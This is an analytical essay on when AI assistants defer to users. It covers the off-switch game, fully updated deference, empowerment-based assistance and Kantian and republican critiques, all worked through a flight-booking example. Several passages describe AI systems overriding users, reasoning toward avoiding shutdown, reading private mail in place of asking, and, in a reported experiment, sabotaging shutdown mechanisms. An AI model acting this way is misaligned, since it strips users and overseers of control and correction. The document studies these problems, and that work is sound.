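When the assistant is 60% confident, it should ask any user whose judgment is better than a coin toss. Below 60%, booking without asking has a negative expected value, so an assistant that doesn't ask will obey the user. Confident assistants are the ones that might override the user.

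### When her answer may be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider human error. Like Milli and colleagues, they use a child in a self-driving car as the extreme case. The car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone, because the car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing that.

For other cases they assume that the human is noisily rational and that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They then prove that the advantage of waiting is

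$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and $\pi'(U)$ is the rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for her. $C$ is the event that she overturns the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of drawing on her knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears if her decisions don't depend on $U$. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if she made them at random.

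*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve or that the human is noisily rational. The human has only two options, so any mistake means picking the worse one. The robot's choice to defer therefore depends only on how often she would refuse a good action or approve a bad one, how likely the action is to be good or bad, and the average gain or loss in each case.

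These two kinds of mistake have different effects. Let $r$ be the probability that she refuses the later flight when it would be better for her, and let $k$ be the probability that she accepts it when it would be worse. With the assistant at 70%, asking beats silent booking when

$$7r + 4.5k < 4.5.$$

Asking and silent booking are equally good for a user who says yes to everything ($r = 0$, $k = 1$), but silent booking is better for one who says no to everything ($r = 1$, $k = 0$). Mistaken approvals alone can never make silent booking better than asking, because approving only lets the assistant do what it would have done anyway. The assistant skips the question only when it expects the user to refuse something she ought to accept, which is the low opinion of her judgment that Quong objects to in paternalists.

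The assistant must also estimate its user's error rate, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's errors from her preferences. Two assistants with the same records of a user but different assumptions about what counts as an error could therefore reach different conclusions about whether to ask her.

Designers could make an assistant ask more often by keeping it less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident robot is less useful, and they find that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose between. If the user errs 20% of the time, an assistant that is 95% confident books the later flight silently, while one whose designers have capped its confidence at 70% asks. If 95% is the right figure, the cap loses her 1.3 points, because asking is worth 7.45 and silent booking 8.75. If 70% is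 right, the cap gains her 2.2 points. The cap is therefore worth having if the designers think there is more than about a 37% chance that 70% is right.

### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argues that conditions like these remove most of the proof's value as a guarantee. He adapts Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. Neth makes Rob more confident by changing the range to −10 to 90, which makes booking worth 40 and asking 40.5. Rob then does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences.

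The formula for the flight gives the same figure, with $G = 0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$ and $L = 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. However small the chance of a misleading answer, Rob will skip the question if he is confident enough. Neth notes that an answer could mislead because Rob mishears it, or because the person giving it is lying or deceiving herself. Designers could tell Rob to assume that people's answers never mislead, but he would then be bad at any task that requires a realistic view of people, such as Neth's example of playing the board game Diplomacy.

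He also points out that a machine can ask for an answer without committing to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which holds that people should never expect to do worse by learning something for free before they decide. That theorem assumes they can still choose any option afterwards, whereas a robot that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she replies. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that Rob has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, since he has no reason to obey it either.

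Some machines might refuse information even when it is free. The theorem applies to a decision maker that maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Following those rules exactly takes too much computing in many realistic problems, so a sensible machine would allow for the possibility that it will revise its beliefs badly. Neth cites his own result that such a machine can sometimes rationally refuse free information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case might also refuse it, because evidence can mislead. Neth doesn't estimate how often either would happen. For an assistant booking flights, misleading answers seem a more practical concern than refusal.

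Neth's most damaging point is that once answers can mislead, whether a robot lets people stop it depends on what it believed about their preferences before asking. Much of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify those preferences correctly, because a robot with imperfect guesses would still let people stop it. But getting the guesses right is presumably just as hard as specifying the preferences.

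He accepts that a machine might still defer almost every time, but replies that one failure could be catastrophic. In an example he takes from Russell, a machine carries out a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. A mistaken flight booking does far less damage, and the user can usually change it, so an assistant that nearly always asks may be good enough when failures are this minor. But we have no general reason to expect failures to be rare, since people often give inaccurate answers about what they want.

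### Confidence that grows with learning

The assistant defers because it is uncertain, but it is designed to reduce that uncertainty, so it may not stay at 70% for long. Suppose it finds three more pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the later flight is better for her. The odds rise from 7:3 to 56:3, or about 95%, and the assistant, which would have asked a user who errs 39% of the time, now won't ask even one who errs 8% of the time.

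Researchers call the general form of this worry the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response to Russell's research centre at Berkeley by MIRI, the organisation of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine defers because the human knows something about her preferences that it doesn't.
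2. Her behaviour gives that knowledge away, so the machine can learn it by watching her.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it expects to satisfy her preferences at least as well by acting on its own estimate as by deferring to her.
4. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can finish learning and then act.

Designers can't escape the problem by making the machine treat her behaviour as uninformative about her preferences. It would then have no reason to ask her questions, because her answers would be uninformative too. And if no evidence could ever reduce its uncertainty, it could average over her possible preferences and pursue the average as a fixed goal, as Russell pointed out.

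Defenders of assistance games reply that the fourth step is harmless if the machine has learned her preferences correctly, because it then does what is best by her own standards. If it has learned them incorrectly, they blame its starting assumptions, such as a range of hypotheses that left out her actual preferences, rather than its learning. They also argue that a machine with good starting assumptions would have strong reasons to learn a lot before doing anything drastic. Some add that it may be a very long time before the machine has nothing left to learn.

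This reply is right about where the fault lies, but accepting it means giving up much of what people hoped to get from an off switch, which they want mainly for cases where the machine's assumptions are wrong. Uncertainty protects a user only from mistakes that the machine considers possible. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips. The robot with no feature for price had the same fault on a small scale. It kept correcting orders for the cheap 8 a.m. flight, however many it saw.

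An everyday assistant may never become certain enough about its user's preferences to stop deferring to her. Her preferences depend on facts about each trip, such as whether her sister has a hospital appointment, and a hundred past trips reveal little about those. However well it knew her, the assistant should remain unsure about her next flight, and the danger is that a badly designed one would be confident anyway.

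Other researchers try to secure deference without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats openness to correction as a separate target instead of trying to encode all of human morality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the machine's other tasks could outweigh them. If designers gave a user's flight orders the same priority, the assistant would book the 6 a.m. flight whether it was 70% or 99% sure that she would regret it. It would also have to follow orders she gave by mistake, unless it could ask her about them first.

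### When the assistant can look instead of asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot could get this information elsewhere, it might do best to disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

An assistant can similarly have an incentive to read the user's mail instead of asking her. Suppose a message in her account would show with certainty which flight is better. Reading it is worth 7 points, the same as asking a user who never errs. If she errs 10% of the time, asking is worth only 5.85 points, so the assistant does better to search her mail and act on what it finds.

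Weaker evidence can also replace the question, whichever flight it favours. Suppose the assistant finds a message in which she tells her sister she wants to arrive rested, and such a message is nine times as likely if the later flight is better. The odds in favour of the later flight rise from 7:3 to 21:1, and the assistant should now ask her only if she errs less than about 7% of the time, down from 39%. If the message instead points equally strongly towards the early flight, the assistant's confidence in the later one falls to about 21%. It should then ask only if she errs less than about 15% of the time, and otherwise book the 6 a.m. flight.

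This is arguably the most important condition for products that connect to a user's mail, calendar and photographs. Companies offer these connections partly so that the user has to answer fewer questions. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, each new data source that helps the assistant predict what she wants also weakens its incentive to consult her.

### What each side knows

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the human is perfectly rational and questions are no burden to her, but she and the assistant each have information the other lacks.

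In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for her, and not running it is worth 0:

| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
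|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Saying yes is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected value is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The assistant does best to run code for version 1.0 without asking and to ask only about code for version 2.0. She then knows from the question which code it has, and the expected value rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So even though she never makes a mistake, the assistant sometimes does best to act without asking her.

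This happens because the assistant can't tell her what it has observed. If it could add "this code is for version 2.0" to its question, she could refuse both bad combinations, and always asking would be worth $(3+5)/4 = 2$. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. They also prove that if the human can tell the assistant everything she has observed, the assistant never needs to defer to her.

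One might then expect an assistant to defer more to a better informed user. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In their example there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant's best plan is to ask every time. She refuses when she sees a 1 and agrees when she sees a 2, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she could accept code B on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0. She can do this safely only if she knows the assistant is asking about code B, so the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. This raises the average payoff to 4/3. With more information,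 she gets a better result on average, but the assistant consults her less.

More communication can also make an assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking. They also look at a user who doesn't consider why the assistant is asking. Telling her more can lead to worse results, which could give the assistant an incentive to keep her less informed.

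How much this matters depends on how easily the assistant can explain what it knows. It can mention a train timetable in one sentence, but a coding agent that has changed thousands of lines may not be able to summarize the changes in a way that lets the user judge them, so her approval is weak evidence that they suit her.

### When she has no settled preference

All of these calculations treat $U$ as a single number that the user knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ask how the machine estimates that number and what happens if there is no single number. In their version, the human first reveals some of her preferences, for example by saying which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine works out a range of tastes that fit her answers, then acts, does nothing or defers.

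They confirm that the machine always defers to a rational human. If she sometimes errs, it has a reason to defer only if it tracks its uncertainty about her preferences, so a machine that settles on a single best guess has no such reason. They also show that she gains nothing by lying about her preferences. This partly answers Neth's worry about strategic answers, but only for a machine whose only aim is to serve her. A user who suspects that her assistant also favours a sponsored airline might well have a reason to exaggerate how much she dislikes changing planes.

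The assistant can learn from such comparisons which flights she prefers, but not how strongly she prefers them. The limit on her error rate depends on that strength. At 95% confidence, if the assistant puts the possible loss from the later flight at 30 points instead of 15, the limit rises from 7% to about 14%. The assistant might therefore rank the flights correctly and still be wrong about whether to ask her.

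Sometimes she can't rank the options, as when she is torn between rest and time with her sister. If the assistant makes her choose, she might pick the early flight one week and the later one the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing someone to choose between options she can't compare makes her look irrational to the machine. An assistant that treated such reversals as errors might put her error rate near 50%. That is above the limit at every level of confidence over 60%, so the assistant would stop consulting her on the choices she finds hardest.

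They propose letting her say that she can't choose, and giving the machine a model of preferences that allows for this answer. They note that companies usually train language models on forced choices between two replies, so raters can't give this answer. If she says she can't choose between the two flights, the assistant should book the one she ordered.

### Which conditions everyday assistants meet

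Some of the conditions are easy to meet for a task like booking a flight. The user is awake for much of the day, the relevant facts fit into a short message, and she can probably answer a question about her own trip correctly far more than 61% of the time. An assistant that was really 70% sure about the later flight ought to ask her. She could meet even the limit for 95% confidence if she read the question carefully, but perhaps not if she answered between meetings. These limits also assume that answering a question takes her no time or effort, which is not quite true.

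The condition that she is the assistant's only source of information is clearly not met, since current products can draw on years of her records. Whether she has a settled preference depends on the request. She probably does if she wants the cheapest of several identical tickets, but may not if she is torn between rest and her sister.

It is much less clear whether current assistants keep a reliable measure of their uncertainty and act on it. Google's published account of its system doesn't describe such a measure. Tests of current models aren't encouraging either. In Yang's test with the founder's email, several models changed the decision without asking, whereas a machine that followed the reasoning of the off-switch game would have asked first.

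Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the system prompt, which developers normally use for instructions that should take precedence. Those models are now about a year old, but the experiment shows that language models do not defer automatically.

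When today's assistants ask, it is often because of a permission setting or a rule from their training, neither of which depends on the proof. A payment step that requires a fingerprint stops an assistant that is 99% sure of its user's wishes as effectively as one that is 70% sure, whereas the incentive to defer in the off-switch game is weakest when the assistant is most confident.

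## Whether deference of this kind respects autonomy

Suppose an assistant asks its user whenever asking is optimal in the off-switch game, and she always gets the flight she chooses. A critic can still object to the assistant's reason for asking. It consults her because she has information it lacks, and it would stop once it had enough.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

A patient's consent tells a surgeon what she wants, and it also makes permissible an operation that would otherwise be an assault. Two surgeons might both ask patients before operating, one to find out whether they want the operation and the other because he thinks he may not operate without their agreement. They would usually behave the same way. But if a patient's notes make it 99% certain that she would say yes, the first surgeon has little reason to ask her, while the second has as much reason as before.

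In the off-switch game, an assistant's only reason to defer to the user is that her decision gives it information about her preferences. But the critic thinks respecting autonomy means treating the user's decision about her own affairs as settling the matter.

The critic can speak of an assistant's "reason" for asking without attributing motives to it, because the reason can simply be the rule that determines when it asks. A defender might reply that programs have no motives, so only their behaviour matters, but this rule affects how the assistant will behave in situations it hasn't met yet. For example, if it asks in order to get information, it will ask less as it reads more of her mail.

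Like the charge of paternalism, this one is strongest when the user has given an order, and weak when she has left something open.

### An assistant that learns from corrections

Until recently, researchers had studied assistance games only in very simple settings, usually with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build a house in Minecraft from a plan that only the player can see. The plan could be any of more than $10^{400}$ structures. A neural network uses the player's actions so far to estimate which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, and the assistant plans its moves from these estimates.

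Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistance-game agent, with an agent trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the assistance-game agent 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistance-game agent than alone.

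Participants were impressed by how the assistance-game agent handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the agent worked out the right height and broke the others itself, which saved the player a lot of work. This shows that such an agent can respond well to correction by real people, because it treats the correction as evidence about the player's plan.

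The experiment couldn't show whether the agent would accept a player's decision that it thought mistaken. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each participant a house, and the agent's score depended only on how closely the result matched that house. If a player had broken a block because she decided she wanted a window there, the scoring would have counted this as an error. Players also couldn't give the agent an order in words, because they could only move, place blocks and break blocks.

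Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in a similar way. A second model would judge, from a written description of the task, whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, and it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the user's own verdict would not affect the reward either. If she changed her mind during the conversation, the second model would still judge the assistant by what she had wanted at the start, unless the designers allowed for such changes.

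### Wright's Kantian criticism

In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) accepts Russell's proposal that machines should learn our objectives, but rejects his account of objectives as preferences over whole future lives. Wright argues that this account leaves out part of human agency. People can adopt an aim, such as helping others, because they see a reason to, and can keep an important promise because breaking it would be wrong. Immanuel Kant called the capacity to act out of respect for moral law our "humanity", and Wright takes it to be the foundation of our moral and legal rights.

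Wright's main example is a patient who refuses a treatment because he is afraid of the pain, although the treatment would serve his overall good. Wright thinks that, under the economic account of choice, the refusal can only be a mistake, and the patient would change his mind if he had better information. A Kantian can say that the patient knows he ought to have the treatment and is giving in to fear.

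If a man refuses treatment out of fear, a machine that aims to satisfy his preferences might conclude that he "really" wants the treatment, and force or manipulate him into having it. If he strongly dislikes being manipulated, Wright expects the machine to treat him at best like a child who won't take her medicine. It would help him overcome his fear so that he accepts the treatment without protest, but it would treat his choice only as a means to his overall good. A Kantian machine would put respecting his refusal before helping him with his fear.

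Part of this criticism is unfair to Russell, who says explicitly that people act irrationally and that machines must take account of how people really think. His machine could recognise that the patient refuses out of fear rather than ignorance. But recognising the fear doesn't determine what the machine should do about it. A machine whose only aim is to satisfy the patient's preferences gives little weight to a refusal it attributes to fear.

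Wright proposes that machines interpret our behaviour as an effort to act autonomously, in Kant's sense, rather than to satisfy preferences. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to know someone's "real" self soon feel entitled to coerce the actual person in its name. In the same way, a machine looking for the patient's rational will might conclude that his refusal of treatment came from fear and wasn't truly his. Wright avoids this by adding that the machine must not assume he has "really" willed the treatment. That restriction protects him more than the Kantian interpretation does, and an assistant could follow it without settling whether Kant or the economists are right about human agency.

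### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different account of what is wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. A slave whose kind master happens never to interfere is still unfree, because he acts only with his master's permission. Pettit calls it domination when another party can interfere at will in choices that are properly yours. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but law and custom would allow him to stop her.

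An assistant with standing permission to book travel may be in a similar position. Today it is 70% sure that its user prefers the later flight, so it asks her. Nobody has interfered with her, but she gets to decide only because the estimate is below a threshold that she may be unable to see. Pettit notes that people under a master's power have a reason to ingratiate themselves. The user would have a similar reason to stay hard to predict, perhaps by not telling her sister that early flights exhaust her in an email the assistant could read.

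The comparison has limits. Domination normally involves someone else's will, and a program may not have one, though the people who built it and chose the threshold do. A more serious difference is that the user can withdraw the assistant's permission, whereas Nora could leave her husband only by giving up a great deal. Someone who can turn off automatic booking in a settings menu is hardly dominated, provided that the setting works and she can manage without the feature.

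Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the probability of interference is what matters for freedom. On their view, a master who is nearly certain never to interfere takes away very little freedom. This seems right about a single flight but is less reassuring over several years, because the probability depends on how much data the assistant has and how its makers have tuned it, and both can change without the user noticing.

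### Counting the wish to decide

Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine that learns everything its user cares about will also learn that she likes to decide for herself, and will count overruling her as bad for her. Russell's definition of preferences is broad enough to include this desire.

The reply works in some cases. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the later flight is better, and its user answers wrongly 10% of the time. By the previous section's figures, booking silently is worth 8.75 points and asking is worth about 8.48, so the assistant doesn't ask. If it also learns that being overruled takes away half a point for her, the value of booking silently falls to 8.25, and the assistant asks.

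But half a point isn't enough if the assistant becomes more confident. At 99%, silent booking is worth 9.25 points even after subtracting the cost of overruling her, and asking is worth about 8.9. More generally, suppose the assistant is certain that its plan would be better for her by $g$ points, she errs with probability $e$, and being overruled costs her $w$. It asks only if

$$g(1-e) > g - w, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > eg.$$

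With $e = 0.1$, $w$ must be more than 1 to protect her decision when the gain is 10 points, and more than 10 when the gain is 100 points. A fixed penalty for overruling her therefore protects her small decisions better than her large ones. The assistant would let her choose her seat, but might overrule her about an operation.

Defenders can answer that people care more about deciding large matters, so $w$ should rise with the stakes, and it often will. But how much people mind being overruled doesn't determine whether a decision is theirs, as the case of the tired user who hardly cares which flight she takes shows. Wright's criticism applies here too, since an assistant that leaves the choice to the patient because overruling him would upset him is managing his feelings, as a parent might with a stubborn child.

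A user who gets used to having things done for her may also come to care less about choosing, and an accurate assistant would then lower $w$ and take over more. Russell recognizes this danger in *Human Compatible* and suggests that the remedy for enfeeblement is cultural rather than technical, since people would need to value autonomy and ability more, and dependence less. He compares machines that hold back for our benefit to a parent who could tie a child's shoelaces but chooses not to, then points out that children can't switch their parents off. An assistant that only learns preferences couldn't supply the cultural remedy, because its standard is whatever people have come to want.

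### Limits that no estimate can outweigh

Designers could avoid these calculations by giving the user's instructions about her own affairs absolute priority, as Benavoli and colleagues propose for shutdown instructions. Moral philosophers have long defended similar absolute limits on what people may do to each other. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson have proposed building some of these limits into machines. As McDonald (2022) explains in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, they would state a version of Kant's ethics in formal logic and require machines to obey principles of universalisation and autonomy. Universalisation means, roughly, acting only on reasons that everyone could act on.

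A fixed limit protects the user's order however confident the assistant is, but the assistant may still try to get her onto the later flight by any means the limit allows. It could make the early flight sound unpleasant, or ask so many questions about the booking that the seats sell out. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* mentions a more dangerous form of this problem, in which a machine that cares about long-term results goes rogue using the "nearest unblocked strategy" compatible with its other principles.

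Further limits could rule out delay and slanted descriptions, but designers are unlikely to think of every possibility, just as they couldn't list every condition for a good anniversary dinner. Changing the assistant's aim would help more. If its job is to inform her decisions well and carry them out, it gains nothing by undermining them. It could still estimate what she wants when she has left a choice open.

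Any limit also needs a definition of "the user's own affairs". A flight her employer pays for is partly the employer's business, and someone has to decide how much. It also matters who can change the limit. If the company that makes the assistant can relax it in the next update without asking her, Pettit would say that she still acts only with the company's permission.

### Widening what the user can do

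A third group of researchers tries to avoid guessing what the user wants by designing assistants to increase her power to affect what happens, which they call empowerment. The idea is related to assistance games, since Russell says even a machine with no information about people's preferences will take "empowering" actions that give them more options.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a standard definition from information theory. Let $\vec A_T$ be a sequence of $T$ actions by the person and $S_T$ the state of the world afterwards. Her empowerment in state $s$ is

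$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec A_T \mid s)} I(\vec A_T; S_T \mid s),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much her actions tell us about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. When each action has a predictable result, this is just the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. Someone who can reach four places has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach eight has 3. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors around a person. It opens only two, because one of the others is too small for her and the last leads somewhere she can already go.

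In their first experiment, a simulated person tried to reach a goal on a grid while an assistant moved heavy blocks out of the way. An assistant that inferred the goal did best when it had only two candidates and one of them was right. It then succeeded every time and needed fewer steps than an assistant that maximised empowerment. But when the person started in the centre of the grid and the true goal wasn't among the candidates, it succeeded in only 55% of trials, while the empowerment assistant succeeded every time. The goal-inferring assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence of where the goal was.

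Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They trained one version of the copilot with a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment, the variety of positions the craft could reach. This version raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly by steadying the craft. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode pilots who wanted to land and hovered instead, since hovering keeps every landing site within reach.

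In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) scaled the idea up by measuring a person's influence over the future under her actual behaviour, rather than the most influence she could have. In a cooperative cooking game, their assistant helped a simulated cook score 91 points in a cramped kitchen. The cook scored 39 with an assistant that inferred her goals and 69 with one that moved at random, so the goal-inferring assistant was a weak baseline. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average by their own goals. One assumption is that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is surely untrue of real goals.

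Work with language models has brought the approach closer to everyday assistants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer would have a real choice. To find that point, they had another language model estimate how likely each continuation was and kept the longest one above a set probability. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted 31% more of them.

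Stopping at a choice is sensible, and programmers could still reject anything the assistant wrote. But the method treats a choice as important if it is hard to predict, and a variable's name may be hard to predict yet hardly matter. A patient's consent to an operation can matter a great deal even when it is easy to predict. A travel assistant using the same rule would leave a choice to the user only when it couldn't guess what she would choose, which is what the critic objected to in the off-switch game.

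The deeper difficulty is that people often exercise autonomy by giving up options. Suppose an assistant can hold seats on both flights for a day. During that time, the user has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment over the booking. Once the assistant buys the non-refundable 6 a.m. ticket she ordered, her empowerment over the booking falls to zero. An assistant that only maximized empowerment would put off the purchase. Myers and colleagues give the weightier example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stand in its way. An assistant that protected people's future options from their present decisions would be paternalistic even if it inferred no preferences.

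It also matters whose options the assistant widens. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one simulated user in a space shared with a bystander. Depending on the set-up, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence over the future in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts. They compare this to a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until her colleagues can't arrange their own work. Each of her requests may be reasonable, but her authority over her own affairs doesn't extend to her colleagues' schedules.

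### The norms of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, and that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, rather than at one person's preferences or the whole of human morality.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe this also describes current training better than the usual account does. When a rater compares two replies and marks one down for being harmful, she is judging whether it meets a standard, not reporting what she would like for herself. They think such judgments are useful evidence of that standard.

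This approach can give an assistant the right reason to defer. A good travel agent books the flight the client chose because choosing is the client's role. The agent may know the client very well and mention that she hated the last early start, but knowing her better doesn't make the decision the agent's. Similarly, in common-law countries, someone who acts for another person generally has a duty to follow that person's lawful instructions.

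However, people disagree about what makes a good assistant. In P. G. Wodehouse's stories, the valet Jeeves gets rid of clothes that his employer loves and schemes to end his engagements, always for his own good, and many readers would like to employ him. If raters shared that taste, a model trained on their judgments could learn that good assistants override their employers' wishes for their own good. Role norms therefore support the user's authority only if they include it. The instruction "be a good assistant" doesn't establish that they do, so designers have to add that norm explicitly and defend it.

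Norms learned this way can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that companies set the training signal when they collect the judgments, and that it doesn't update by itself once people are using the model. Ideas about how much an assistant should do unasked are changing quickly, so a model could apply outdated norms to someone who never shared them.

Clients can rely on human assistants partly because those who keep ignoring instructions can be fired, and in some professions can be sued or lose their license. The user of an AI assistant depends more on the company, which can change how the assistant behaves for millions of people in one update. By Pettit's standard, the choice of flights is hers only if she can find out what rule the assistant follows when it disagrees with her, and can either hold the company to that rule or take over the booking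 herself.

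## What human-centered design adds

A user can find out what rule her assistant follows, or stop a booking and take it over, only if someone has built a way to do so. Researchers in human-computer interaction were working on such features long before language models existed. They usually start with what a person can see, change and undo on the screen, and consider later what the software should infer about her.

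### The 1997 debates

At two conferences in early 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated software agents, which are programs that act for a user while she does something else. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates, and they read like an early version of today's dispute over AI assistants.

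Maes wanted software that could take the initiative because it knew the user's preferences. She compared it to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what he knows about his client. One of her group's programs tracked which web pages a person read and searched ahead through the links for others she might like. With another, Kasbah, a student could have an agent sell a U2 album within two months. The agent would ask \$12 at first, accept no less than \$9, and hold out until near the deadline. Maes thought people would have to delegate like this because the web was too large and disorganised to manage by hand.

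Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, and users narrowed them down with sliders and buttons. He argued that people who understand and control a program can take responsibility for what they do with it. According to the press release for CHI 97, the 1997 conference that hosted the second debate, his side argued that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

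Maes pointed out that Shneiderman himself used an autofocus camera, which was a sort of agent. As they spoke, Alan Wexelblat was photographing them with that camera, and almost all of his pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that it focuses on whatever is in a small area at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman concluded that using an agent well takes some knowledge. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for not warning the photographer.

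By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal. Maes said that agents complement a good interface, that users must be able to bypass them, and that designers should let a user see the agent's model of her. Shneiderman liked this last principle but saw few people following it. He accepted that software may adapt out of sight if its visible behaviour stays predictable, as a car engine adjusts itself without changing what the pedal does. In *Human-Centered AI*, a later essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he describes Maes as advancing a vision of "machine autonomy". This overstates their disagreement, since she had told the audience that she preferred not to call her programs autonomous.

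They still disagreed about how often people want to be in charge. Maes thought users sometimes want to be couch potatoes and have an agent pick the film. But she said she had chosen tasks where mistakes, such as suggesting a dull web page, would do little harm. Her argument is therefore stronger for restaurant recommendations than for an assistant that buys plane tickets.

### Automation and control as separate scales

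In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone. On a single scale like this, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces it with two scales, so that a product can be high or low on each:

| | Low automation | High automation |
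|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Surgical robot, digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for both high automation and high human control. The exceptions include airbags, which have to work before anyone could react, and pianos, which people play partly for the satisfaction of mastering them.

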